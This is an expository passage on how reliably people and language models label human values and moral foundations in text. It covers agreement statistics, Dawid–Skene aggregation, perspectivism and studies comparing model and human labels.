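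GPT-4o, with no training specific to the task, had an average correlation of 0.165 with individual raters, lower than the raters had with each other. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed most. That raised the correlation to 0.294, about as high as for the averaged ratings of eight or more people. An average cancels out individual quirks, so a model that predicts it well will be closer to most people than they are to each other, even if it doesn't understand the posts better than a person would.

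### Which values divide people most

For each value, Epstein and colleagues also measured how far a person's rating was from the average of other people's ratings of the same post. The table below shows some of the nineteen values. The middle column gives the average rating on posts that GPT-4o had not picked out for that value.

| Value | Average rating (0 to 6) | Average gap from the other raters |
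|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Humility | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Dependability | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| Concern for all people | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Resources | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Personal security | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The size of a value's gap probably depends more on how often people see the value than on how subjective it is, although the researchers treat the values with the largest gaps as the most subjective. Ranking all nineteen values by average rating gives almost the same order as ranking them by gap (rank correlation 0.95). If nearly everyone gives personal security a 0, its gap will be small, even if people would understand it very differently in a post where it mattered. There is some separate evidence that humility is hard to identify, because it was the only value for which people did not give significantly higher ratings to the posts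 that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing it.

Some of the disagreement depends on what the raters care about. For eight of the nineteen values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. The eight are achievement, dominance, resources, stimulation, both forms of self-direction and both forms of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Raters who tend to choose high numbers on every scale could produce the same pattern, but we would then expect it for most of the values. None of the eight is among the seven values with the largest gaps, so projection doesn't explain where people differed most.

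If readers differ in consistent ways, the values a particular reader will see in a text should be predictable. In a pilot study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers used the results to choose the 25 questions that best captured how people differed. All 1,079 raters in the main study answered these questions, each of which asked how far a post reflected a given value. A statistical model then combined each person's answers with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's prediction. The correlation between the statistical model's predictions and that person's ratings was 0.334.

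That is the best result in the study, and it means that at least some of the disagreement is predictable, whether or not it counts as error. Personalising the predictions raised the score from 0.294 to 0.334, a much smaller gain than fine-tuning produced. The researchers tested the model on new posts but not on new people, so it might do worse for someone whose ratings it had never seen.

### How much expertise helps

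Sixty-six values researchers read 2,648 texts (74,231 sentences) for Scharfbillig and colleagues and highlighted 43,248 passages. Most texts had two annotators, but 12 per cent had only one. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.486 for the nineteen values and 0.546 with those values merged into Schwartz's original ten. Agreement varied widely between languages.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, nineteen values |
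|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |

With nineteen values, only the Greek team passed 0.667, the lowest alpha from which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions. All nine teams followed the same guide and training programme. Team size doesn't explain the differences, because the Dutch team was the smallest and did little better than the two largest. Practice material doesn't explain them either, because the English team had the most flashcards in its own language and still fell short of 0.667. Each team held its own fortnightly meetings, where some may have settled on shared habits for awkward cases, so high agreement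 could reflect those habits as easily as a better grasp of Schwartz's theory.

The alphas also leave out an important source of disagreement, which is whether to highlight a passage at all. They cover only passages that two annotators both highlighted, with at least half of the words in common. For example, two annotators marked a sentence about finding qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One labelled it as concern for all people and the other as societal security, which counted as a disagreement in alpha. If one of them had skipped the sentence, a curator would have dealt with it, but alpha would have been unaffected.

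Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Milkova and colleagues that found experts' alpha to be only about 0.10 to 0.11 higher than non-experts', a third of the gap between the Greek and German teams. Practice doesn't seem to have helped much, since alpha stayed fairly stable within each language over the almost year-long campaign. The 21 curators then settled the remaining disagreements by consulting the guide and a record of earlier decisions. The published labels are therefore more consistent than the alphas indicate, though other curators might have settled some cases differently.

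Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing annotators who agree. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 students for two months with lectures, readings and practice, then kept the best five. They judged the students partly on how closely each student's labels matched the others', so the high agreement on Reddit comments is partly a result of selection. The researchers warn that focusing on maximising agreement can inflate it artificially and suppress real variation, and they encouraged their annotators to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs.

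### Whether a text has any moral content

Skorski and Landowska report PABAK for each of the five foundations and for whether a text has any moral content, meaning at least one foundation.

| Text | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit comments | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
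| News segments | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In tweets and Reddit comments, annotators agree much less on whether a text has any moral content than on whether it expresses a particular moral foundation, even though it should be easier to see that a comment moralises than to say how. The explanation is mostly arithmetic. PABAK is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the proportion of comments on which two annotators agree, so a PABAK of 0.38 for any moral content means that they disagreed on 31 per cent of the Reddit comments. For single foundations, they disagreed on between 8.5 per cent (sanctity) and 18 per cent (fairness).

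If one annotator marks a comment for care and the other marks nothing, they agree on four of the five foundations, because both left those blank, but disagree about whether the comment has moral content. Disagreements about single foundations therefore add up. For Reddit comments, the five disagreement rates sum to 63 per cent. The disagreement rate for any moral content is lower because annotators can disagree about foundations and still agree that a comment has moral content. If one marks only care and the other only fairness, for example, they disagree on two foundations but both find moral content.

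Comments that both annotators left blank also explain much of the difference between foundations. By majority vote, Trager and colleagues' annotators found sanctity in 2 per cent of comments, loyalty in 4 per cent, authority in 6 per cent and care in 13 per cent. The rarer the foundation, the higher its PABAK score: 0.83 for sanctity, 0.82 for loyalty, 0.78 for authority and 0.67 for care. (The annotators labelled fairness as two separate foundations, so it has no single figure.) Despite sanctity's high score, two annotators disagreed about it on about four times as many comments as a majority found it in.

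Most of Trager and colleagues' kappas were low, as expected with rare labels, so they also reported PABAK. But rare labels raise PABAK. If each annotator saw some moral content in a third of the Reddit comments and sanctity in 6 per cent, the disagreement rates they observed would give a kappa of about 0.30 for any moral content and 0.25 for sanctity, even though sanctity had the higher PABAK.

The score of 1.00 for news is an artefact. The news collection records only positive labels, so it doesn't show when an annotator read a segment and found no moral content. Every annotator in the data therefore said yes to "any moral content", which makes disagreement impossible. Skorski and Landowska themselves call the category unreliable for the news data.

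The news collection has the lowest scores for single foundations of the three. It lacks most of the shared blanks that raise PABAK in the other two, so its low scores may not be due only to the crowdworkers' lack of training. It has 73,001 annotations for 54,867 segments, so at least two-thirds of the segments have only one annotation and can't be used to measure agreement.

### Answering questions or marking freely

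*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version of the argument dataset, which had 5,270 arguments, mostly from the United States. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for all 54 values on a list based mainly on Schwartz's. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used the same method for 4,780 new arguments and rehired 13 of the original 27 crowdworkers, who answered 774,360 yes/no questions. Their alpha was 0.41. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert it, this implies that when one crowdworker said an argument relied on a certain value, another agreed slightly less than half the time.

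An annotator who has to answer a question about every value makes a judgement even when the answer is no. When annotators instead highlight whatever they notice, a blank could mean that the text expresses no value, or that the annotator missed one or thought it too faint to mention. This is another reason not to compare the alpha for arguments with the slightly higher one for political texts. The crowdworkers' alpha measures agreement on whether each value was present, while the researchers' alpha covers only which label they chose for passages that both had already marked.

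Long lists of questions may also encourage people to find values. In the argument dataset, 94 per cent of the arguments had at least two values, while most sentences in the political texts had one or none, though the texts and instructions also differed. Scharfbillig and colleagues told their annotators to look for the dominant value in ambiguous cases, partly to improve reliability. This rule makes free marking more like a forced choice. It probably raises agreement, but it omits second values that some readers would see.

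Questions can cover what an assistant's advice omits, which is a clear advantage. For example, two annotators can each answer whether the constructed reply considers who else could look after the mother. But whoever writes the codebook would need to think of that question in advance.

### Explicit values and longer texts

People seem to disagree more when they have to infer the value. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, one post reported that an intense solar storm would reach Earth that night. One rater praised the post for informing others, which the researchers interpret as seeing care or universal concern in the decision to share the news. Another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which the researchers connect to humility and nature. In another post, an American football player thanked a teacher from his childhood. One rater thought the post was about thanking the people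 who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success. Neither post states a value, and the raters focused on different aspects of each one.

Arguments often leave their values unstated too. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of an argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted. The argument names no value, but a reader might connect it with behaving properly or with having a safe country. They also cite Kobbe and colleagues, who found that people had low agreement when labelling arguments with moral foundations and attributed this to the vagueness of the foundations.

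Stating values outright doesn't always make them easier to label. Each item in the argument dataset has a conclusion and a premise that supports or opposes it, and the crowdworkers had to find the values behind the premise. In the arguments from a collection of Islamic texts and from *The New York Times*, the conclusion often mentioned values too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report in their 2023 version that this confused some of the crowdworkers.

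Longer texts should also lower agreement, because they give annotators more passages to consider and more values to choose from. The existing figures are a poor test of this. Reddit allows comments of 10,000 characters or more, while a tweet has at most 280, yet PABAK is higher on Reddit for loyalty, authority and sanctity, and about the same for care and fairness. Rare labels and the selection of annotators could easily explain that. Agreement can be low on short texts too. The premises in the argument dataset average 24 words, and the crowdworkers had an alpha of only 0.41.

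## Whether disagreement is error or a difference of view

When crowdworkers reach an alpha of only 0.41 on short arguments, they may be making mistakes or reading the arguments differently. Many researchers treat disagreement as noise around a correct label, and reduce it by training annotators, dropping unreliable ones and combining the remaining labels. *Perspectivism* is the view that disagreement often records real differences in how people interpret a text, so combining the labels destroys information. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for such differences in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which only requires keeping every annotator's labels, from strong perspectivism, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

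In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that the older approach confuses two meanings of "biased". If the average label counts as the truth, anyone far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone who has nursed a parent may notice things in the constructed reply that most annotators miss, which would make the average the worse guide. Perspectivists still need a way to remove careless labels without removing unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend, as one method, including a few items so clear that no attentive reader could disagree about them.

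### Answers without a settled view

Both approaches assume that annotators have a view of the text to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for the ratings that developers use to train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They draw on survey research, where a *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly correlated. A *constructed preference* has slightly more basis than a non-attitude, because the person forms it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

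In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of assistant replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

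These figures are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The two categories also differ mainly in content, since inconsistent answers about a greeting count as non-attitudes, while inconsistent answers about a controversial question count as constructed preferences. So the finding that value-laden content mostly produced constructed preferences follows largely from the definitions. Still, the finding suggests that people's answers on contested topics depend partly on what they happen to be thinking about.

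In a second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The less consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and leaving out the people who give lower ratings may remove a point of view as well as errors. Value labels also differ from ratings, because a person can have firm views about duty to parents without being sure which label fits "healthy boundaries".

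### How majority vote and Dawid–Skene choose a label

*Majority vote* gives each item the label that most annotators chose. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that this treats all annotators as equally reliable. The *Dawid–Skene model*, from 1979, instead gives each annotator an error table, which lists how often they assign each label when the true label is *k*. For three annotators who give the labels *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃, the probability that the true label is *k* is

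*P*(*k*) = *d*(*k*) × *A*₁(*l*₁ | *k*) × *A*₂(*l*₂ | *k*) × *A*₃(*l*₃ | *k*) / *S*

Here *d*(*k*) is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and *A*₁(*l*₁ | *k*) is the entry in the first annotator's error table for label *l*₁ when the true label is *k*. *S* is the sum of the numerators for all possible labels, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30 per cent of sentences truly express self-direction. Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Carla, label the sentence about healthy boundaries, sentence 4 of the constructed reply.

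| | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no | Label for sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |

For "yes", the numerator is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0432. For "no", it is 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0172. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.0432 / 0.0604, or 0.72. A majority vote would give "no", but under the model Ana's "yes" is more probable because she rarely answers "yes" when the correct label is "no".

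In practice nobody knows the error tables, so the model estimates them from the labels. It usually starts by treating the majority labels as true and calculates each annotator's error table from them. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label, updates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. An annotator's estimated reliability therefore depends on how often they agree with the others, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels".

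The model assumes that each item has one true label, that annotators make their errors independently, and that each annotator's error rates are the same for every item. These assumptions cause problems when a minority reads the texts differently but consistently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 replies for whether each one favours independence over family duty. Carla thinks advice to set limits on caring can help people care for longer, so she marks only half of the replies that Ana and Ben mark as favouring independence.

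| Number of replies | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 | No | No | No |

The model estimates with certainty that 40 replies favour independence and that Carla misses half of them. If someone who reads like Carla replaces Ben, it estimates with equal certainty that only 20 do, and that Ana wrongly marks a quarter of the other 80. Changing one annotator halves the count, partly because the model assumes that annotators err independently and so counts two people with the same outlook as two separate confirmations.

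Other models in this family have the same problem. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or guesses according to personal habit. With the original three annotators, Carla would count as guessing on half of the replies, always with a no. The same caution applies to the model Skorski and Landowska use.

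The probabilities that aggregation methods assign to labels can be poorly calibrated even where a correct answer exists. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities with known answers in 39 human-labelled datasets. Dawid–Skene was generally overconfident, while majority vote, with the share of votes taken as the probability, was underconfident.

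Some newer models don't assume that each item has a single true label. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) gives each item a distribution of subjective labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate labels for different groups of annotators while still filtering out spam. It could keep Carla's reading if she belonged to a group that shared it, but would probably treat it as error if the groups were based on traits unrelated to the disagreement.

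### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Asking people to label the same text again is the most direct way to tell error from a difference of view. Careless mistakes and improvised answers should change between occasions, while a settled reading should stay the same. Researchers hardly ever do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported such a test.

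The few results differ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. When they rated the same pair again after a delay, their ratings never changed by more than one point, yet agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. That looks like a stable difference of view, although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity twice, and their second scores correlated more with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Their first scores had barely correlated with each other, so much of the early disagreement probably came from how they understood the task.

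Even an expert can label the same text differently on different occasions. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the narrative function of each, then repeated the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had devised the labels. The study covers only one person, who labelled plots rather than values. But if value labels behave similarly, some disagreements in a single round of annotation will reflect passing interpretations rather than lasting differences of view.

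A repeat test can't detect an annotator who misunderstands the codebook the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Carla's labels could be perfectly stable for a similar reason.

If disagreement reflects points of view, annotators' characteristics should also predict it. Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight values, people who held the value more strongly saw it more often. Demographic traits have a mixed record. In the hate speech research that Fleisig and colleagues review, one study found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation were poor predictors when modelled separately. Another found that race mattered, and that people's opinions about whether toxic content is a problem improved prediction a great deal. Failure to predict disagreement is weak evidence that it is noise, because the researchers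 may have measured the wrong traits.

Written reasons can show what annotators had in mind. The LiveNLI dataset contains such reasons for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators could choose several labels, but *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that they chose just one in 83 per cent of responses, so most people had a clear judgement and much of the variation was between people. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13 per cent of the same dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Annotators can therefore agree on a label while differing in their view of the text. For example, Ana and Ben might both label sentence 4 as self-direction, Ana because it tells the user to live their own life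 and Ben because it leaves the user to decide how much care to give.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) use annotators' written reasons to group annotations by similar values, then predict the labels in each group. To assign a new annotation to a group, their method needs the annotator's reason for the label. That reason often reveals the label itself, so accurate predictions made this way wouldn't be strong evidence that values explain the disagreement.

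### Predicting which arguments will divide annotators

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict disagreement from the text alone. They used the argument dataset by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, limited to eight frequent values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as subjective for a value unless all four annotators agreed about that value.

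The indirect approach to predicting disagreement was to predict each annotator's labels and check whether they differed. The direct approach was to train a model on whether the annotators had disagreed. The direct approach had an average F1 score of 0.80 using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.36 for the best version of the indirect approach and 0.51 for random guessing. Part of the gap may be because the researchers balanced the training data for the direct approach by paraphrasing arguments from the rarer class, which they couldn't do for the indirect one.

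The result suggests that some arguments are more divisive than others in ways a model can learn, but it doesn't show why. If four people each randomly mislabel 5 per cent of clear arguments, nearly one argument in five will count as subjective. Such mistakes are also more likely on long or badly written arguments, so a model could predict them too. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate subjectivity from noise, and suggest using the predictions to decide where to collect more labels. That seems sensible, particularly if some of the new labels come from the same people.

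### Asking annotators to reconsider

Discussion should correct misunderstandings but leave genuine differences in place. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested discussion with a language model. Each of 133 people labelled whether a product review was sarcastic, and whether a sentence expressed that someone had lived or died in a particular place. They then discussed both labels with Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model instructed to ask Socratic questions about their reasoning without adding outside knowledge. Afterwards, they labelled the items again.

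People changed 24 per cent of their labels on the place task, which has official guidelines, but only 6 per cent on sarcasm. This fits the idea that discussion mainly corrects errors. However, Khadar and colleagues compared their results with a 2018 study by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which people discussed the same items with each other and changed fewer labels on places (8 per cent) than on sarcasm (11 per cent). Changing a label after a discussion is therefore not a reliable sign that the first label was a mistake.

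On place items with a known answer, accuracy rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Judging from the percentages, false claims that the relation was present fell from 25 to 16 out of 71 labels, while false denials rose from 8 to 9, so the whole gain came from annotators becoming stricter. The model sometimes wrongly told them that the relation had to be explicit. This advice could have raised accuracy, because most errors were false claims that the relation was present. The study also had no comparison group that relabelled without a discussion.

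The share of labels that people felt very sure about rose from 58 to 85 per cent. The model usually ended up approving their reasoning, and one participant called it "an echo chamber". Value labels have no answer key that would show whether a model like this is improving people's judgement or just making them more confident.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) wanted annotators to explain their judgements rather than converge. They used *reflexive annotation*, in which people consider how their own background affects their labels. Thirty crowdworkers rated the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert, highlighted the passages that mattered, and tagged each passage with relevant parts of their identity and a short reason. Five also gave interviews. The beauty advert promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", which pleased one woman who was unhappy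 with her skin, while another took it to mean she was not pretty enough. One participant rated the job advert very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people.

The two women differed over what the phrase meant to them, while the other participant had overlooked something. The ratings alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. The task told people to connect their judgements to their identity, so the results can't show that identity caused the judgements. The task was also demanding. Participants took 32 minutes on average for two short texts, some found it painful to recall discrimination, and some wrote almost nothing.

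### Whether a choice was made and whether it was right

Suppose Ana says the constructed reply favours independence over family duty, and Carla says it doesn't. Some of the evidence is easy to check. The reply recommends taking the job, starts with the salary and never mentions the brother and sister. If Carla missed the recommendation, she made a mistake, and perspectivism gives no reason to preserve her label.

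But Carla may have read every word and concluded that regular visits and some limits on caring are a good way to fulfil a duty to a parent. "Favours" is a comparison, and Ana may be comparing the reply with one that suggests staying nearby, while Carla compares it with one that ignores the mother's illness. If the codebook doesn't specify the alternative, the label can be right for Ana and wrong for Carla. Both could agree that the reply gives less weight to staying near the mother than a reply recommending that the user turn the job down. A codebook that names the comparison would settle this part of the dispute, though they could still disagree about what family duty requires.

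Ben may never have thought about whether visits are enough. He says yes today but might say no next month. Under majority vote, his answer would decide between Ana's and Carla's, and a perspectivist dataset would record it as a third perspective. Neither method would show that he has no settled view, but asking him again later might.

Annotators can also disagree about whether the reply made the right choice, which is a separate question from whether it made one. Carla may find the advice so obviously sensible that she doesn't see a choice, while Ana may mark it because she dislikes it. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which the wording of the question affected the answers. Annotators judged, for instance, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less likely to report a violation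 than the features that constituted one. Similarly, asking whether a reply steers the user unfairly would probably produce fewer marks than asking whether it recommends moving away.

A codebook can have annotators record first what a reply recommends, then whether another reasonable writer could have recommended something else, and last whether they agree with the advice. The second answer still depends partly on the annotator's values. If the reply advises someone choosing between taking a job and staying with a sick parent, an annotator who thinks no decent person would leave the parent, or no sensible person would turn down the job, may deny that both options were reasonable.

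## How the list of values changes the labels

Even when annotators agree about what a reply recommends and what else it could have recommended, they can only record this with the labels on their list. The list can affect the result in four ways. It may leave out a value (coverage), divide values more or less finely (granularity), or allow one label, several labels or a rating (response format). Annotators may also understand a label differently from the people who wrote the codebook (definitions). Studies often vary several of these at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

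### The constructed reply under three lists

The table below shows one way an annotator could reasonably label the reply about the job offer if they infer implied values and notice that the brother and sister are missing.

| Part of the reply | Schwartz's nineteen values | Five moral foundations | Free-form label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Higher pay, even after rent | Resources | None | Financial security |
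| 2. More senior roles | Achievement | None | Career advancement |
| 3. Normal to feel torn | Caring | Care | Emotional validation |
| 4. Healthy boundaries | Self-direction in action, or personal security | None | Healthy boundaries |
| 5. Accept the offer and visit | Achievement and caring | Care | Balancing work and family |
| Brother and sister left out | Caring or dependability | Fairness or loyalty | Shared responsibility |

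The moral foundations give the most misleading picture. Care is the only one that matches anything the reply says, so a count based on them would record the reply as advice about caring, although most readers would say it favours the job. Schwartz's values capture both sides of the dilemma, but they label both comforting the user in sentence 3 and visiting the mother in sentence 5 as caring, so the labels don't show who benefits.

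Free-form labels capture these distinctions, but two annotators will rarely choose the same words. For sentence 1, one might write "financial security" and the other "being sensible with money". Someone then has to decide which labels mean the same thing, which produces another list of values with the same four problems.

Some choices are about how to answer rather than what the user should do. Suppose the reply had begun with a statement that firm advice depended on knowing how ill the mother was, and had then listed six things to find out. Free-form labels could include "epistemic caution" and "thoroughness", but none of the five foundations covers either. Schwartz's refined list includes humility, but the guidelines quoted in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) apply it to a sentence about being satisfied with what we have, which is different from epistemic caution.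 Thoroughness could go under achievement or dependability, but then a count of those labels couldn't distinguish a careful answer from one that praises promotion or loyalty to friends.

### Values missing from the list

Researchers can add a missing value to the list. Some versions of moral foundations theory, for example, include a sixth foundation, liberty, which *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) defines as defending individual freedoms against excessive control. In *MoVa*, a collection of 16 datasets labelled under four frameworks, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply the new label. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made only one error on liberty in 132 short scenarios written by psychologists. Everyday statements were less clear. For example, the model marked liberty in a statement that people should be free to choose their relationships, but the original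 annotators had not.

Annotators would probably disagree about whether liberty also fits "healthy boundaries", because the mother's illness limits what the user can do but nobody is controlling the user. Adding a value to the list gives annotators another label for a passage, but also another distinction to disagree about.

How much a list leaves out also depends on who applies it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected 588 morals that people had written for summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, in 14 languages. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392 morals for the same stories. Both models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values, if any, each moral expressed. The table shows the share of morals in which they found none.

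| | GPT-4o as annotator | Gemini 2.5 Flash as annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written morals | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Model-written morals | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Given the same texts, list and prompt, Gemini found a value and GPT-4o found none in at least 31 per cent of the human-written morals. A researcher using only GPT-4o might conclude that Schwartz's list misses a third of the lessons people draw from stories, but with Gemini the list would seem to cover nearly all of them. No human labelled the morals, so we can't tell which model's labels are more accurate. Some morals, such as "Fate always finds you", do seem hard to place, and Wu and Piper warn that fixed frameworks may not cover everything readers take from a story.

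The comparisons between groups were more stable. Both annotators found values more often in the model-written morals than in the human-written ones, and the order of the ten values by frequency was similar for both (rank correlation 0.87). They gave the same yes/no answer for 85.3 per cent of the labels, including values that both left blank. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals for being too similar to model-written ones. The replaced morals may well have been those that fit Schwartz's list most easily, so the gap between human and model morals may be somewhat exaggerated.

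### The same texts under two frameworks

The best way to measure how a framework affects labels would be to have the same people label the same texts under two frameworks, using the same response format. Very few studies come close to this design. The datasets in *MoVa* mostly contain different texts for each framework, with tweets and Reddit comments for moral foundations, for example, but arguments and social scenarios for Schwartz's values.

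*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses two frameworks on the same items, a set of 140 statements for language models to rank. But each statement gets exactly one of Schwartz's refined values and any number of moral foundations, so the response format changes along with the framework. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) uses both frameworks to describe the options in moral dilemmas. Three language models assigned the labels, and people decided about forty cases where the models disagreed. Neither design can show whether people agree more under one framework than the other.

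Schwartz's theory places similar values next to each other on a circle, so researchers have grounds to treat a disagreement between neighboring values as less serious than one between distant values. They can't rank disagreements this way with moral foundations theory because, as *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) points out, it doesn't specify any relationship among the foundations.

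### A forced choice among ten values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about which values annotators confuse. The researchers started with 70,649 Russian texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics or classed as inappropriate in an earlier dataset. ValueLlama, a model specialised for measuring values, assigned one of Schwartz's ten values to each text. GPT-4.1-mini separately labelled 43,165 of them and could also answer "none". The two models chose the same value for only 14,516 texts. From these, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value and used the agreed value as the reference label.

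This selection makes the test easier than labelling ordinary text, because it excludes every text on which GPT-4.1-mini and ValueLlama disagreed. Judging from the rates the researchers give for each value, GPT-4.1-mini answered "none" for about 19 per cent of the 43,165 texts and chose a different value from ValueLlama for nearly half. The share of texts excluded also varied by value. The models agreed on 58 per cent of the texts ValueLlama had labelled as power, but only 19 per cent of those it had labelled as stimulation.

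Twelve people then labelled the 1,000 texts, two people per text. Each person had to choose one value per text and could consult definitions and examples. Twenty-one models did the same task, but were given only the names of the values and ranked their three best choices. The researchers excluded one model from the main analysis because it often failed to give a usable answer.

| Result | Share of texts |
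|---|---|
| Both people chose the reference value | 61.1% |
| At least one person chose it | 95.0% |
| The two people chose the same value | 62.4% (kappa 0.58) |
| A model's first choice was the reference value | 68.3% |
| One of a model's three choices was the reference value | 89.2% |

The average person's 78.1 per cent match with the reference labels is more informative than the 95.0 per cent, which counts a text as a match if either of two people chose the reference label. If two people each match 78.1 per cent of the time and miss independently, at least one will match on 95.2 per cent of the texts and both on 61.0 per cent, which is almost exactly what happened. A kappa of 0.58 is also fairly low for texts chosen because two models had found the same value in them.

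The best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, matched the reference labels on 85.9 per cent of texts, more often than the average person did. This doesn't show that it identifies values better than people do, because models created those labels and Gemma may share some of those models' tendencies.

When a model's first choice was wrong, it was a neighbour of the reference value on Schwartz's circle 50.9 per cent of the time. Shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors would reduce this to 24.4 per cent. The reference value was among the model's other two choices in 87.5 per cent of the errors that fell on a neighbour, compared with 47.2 per cent of other errors.

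Some of these confusions went mostly in one direction.

| Reference value | Value chosen instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The direction of labelling errors affects counts of each value. Models mislabelled stimulation as hedonism and hedonism as stimulation at similar rates, so these errors partly cancelled out. They also mislabelled universalism as benevolence, but rarely made the reverse error. Partly as a result, models gave universalism as their first choice for only 5.8 per cent of the texts, although it was the reference value for 10 per cent. In the universalism texts most often mislabelled as benevolence, the models typically treated concern for everyone as care for particular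 people.

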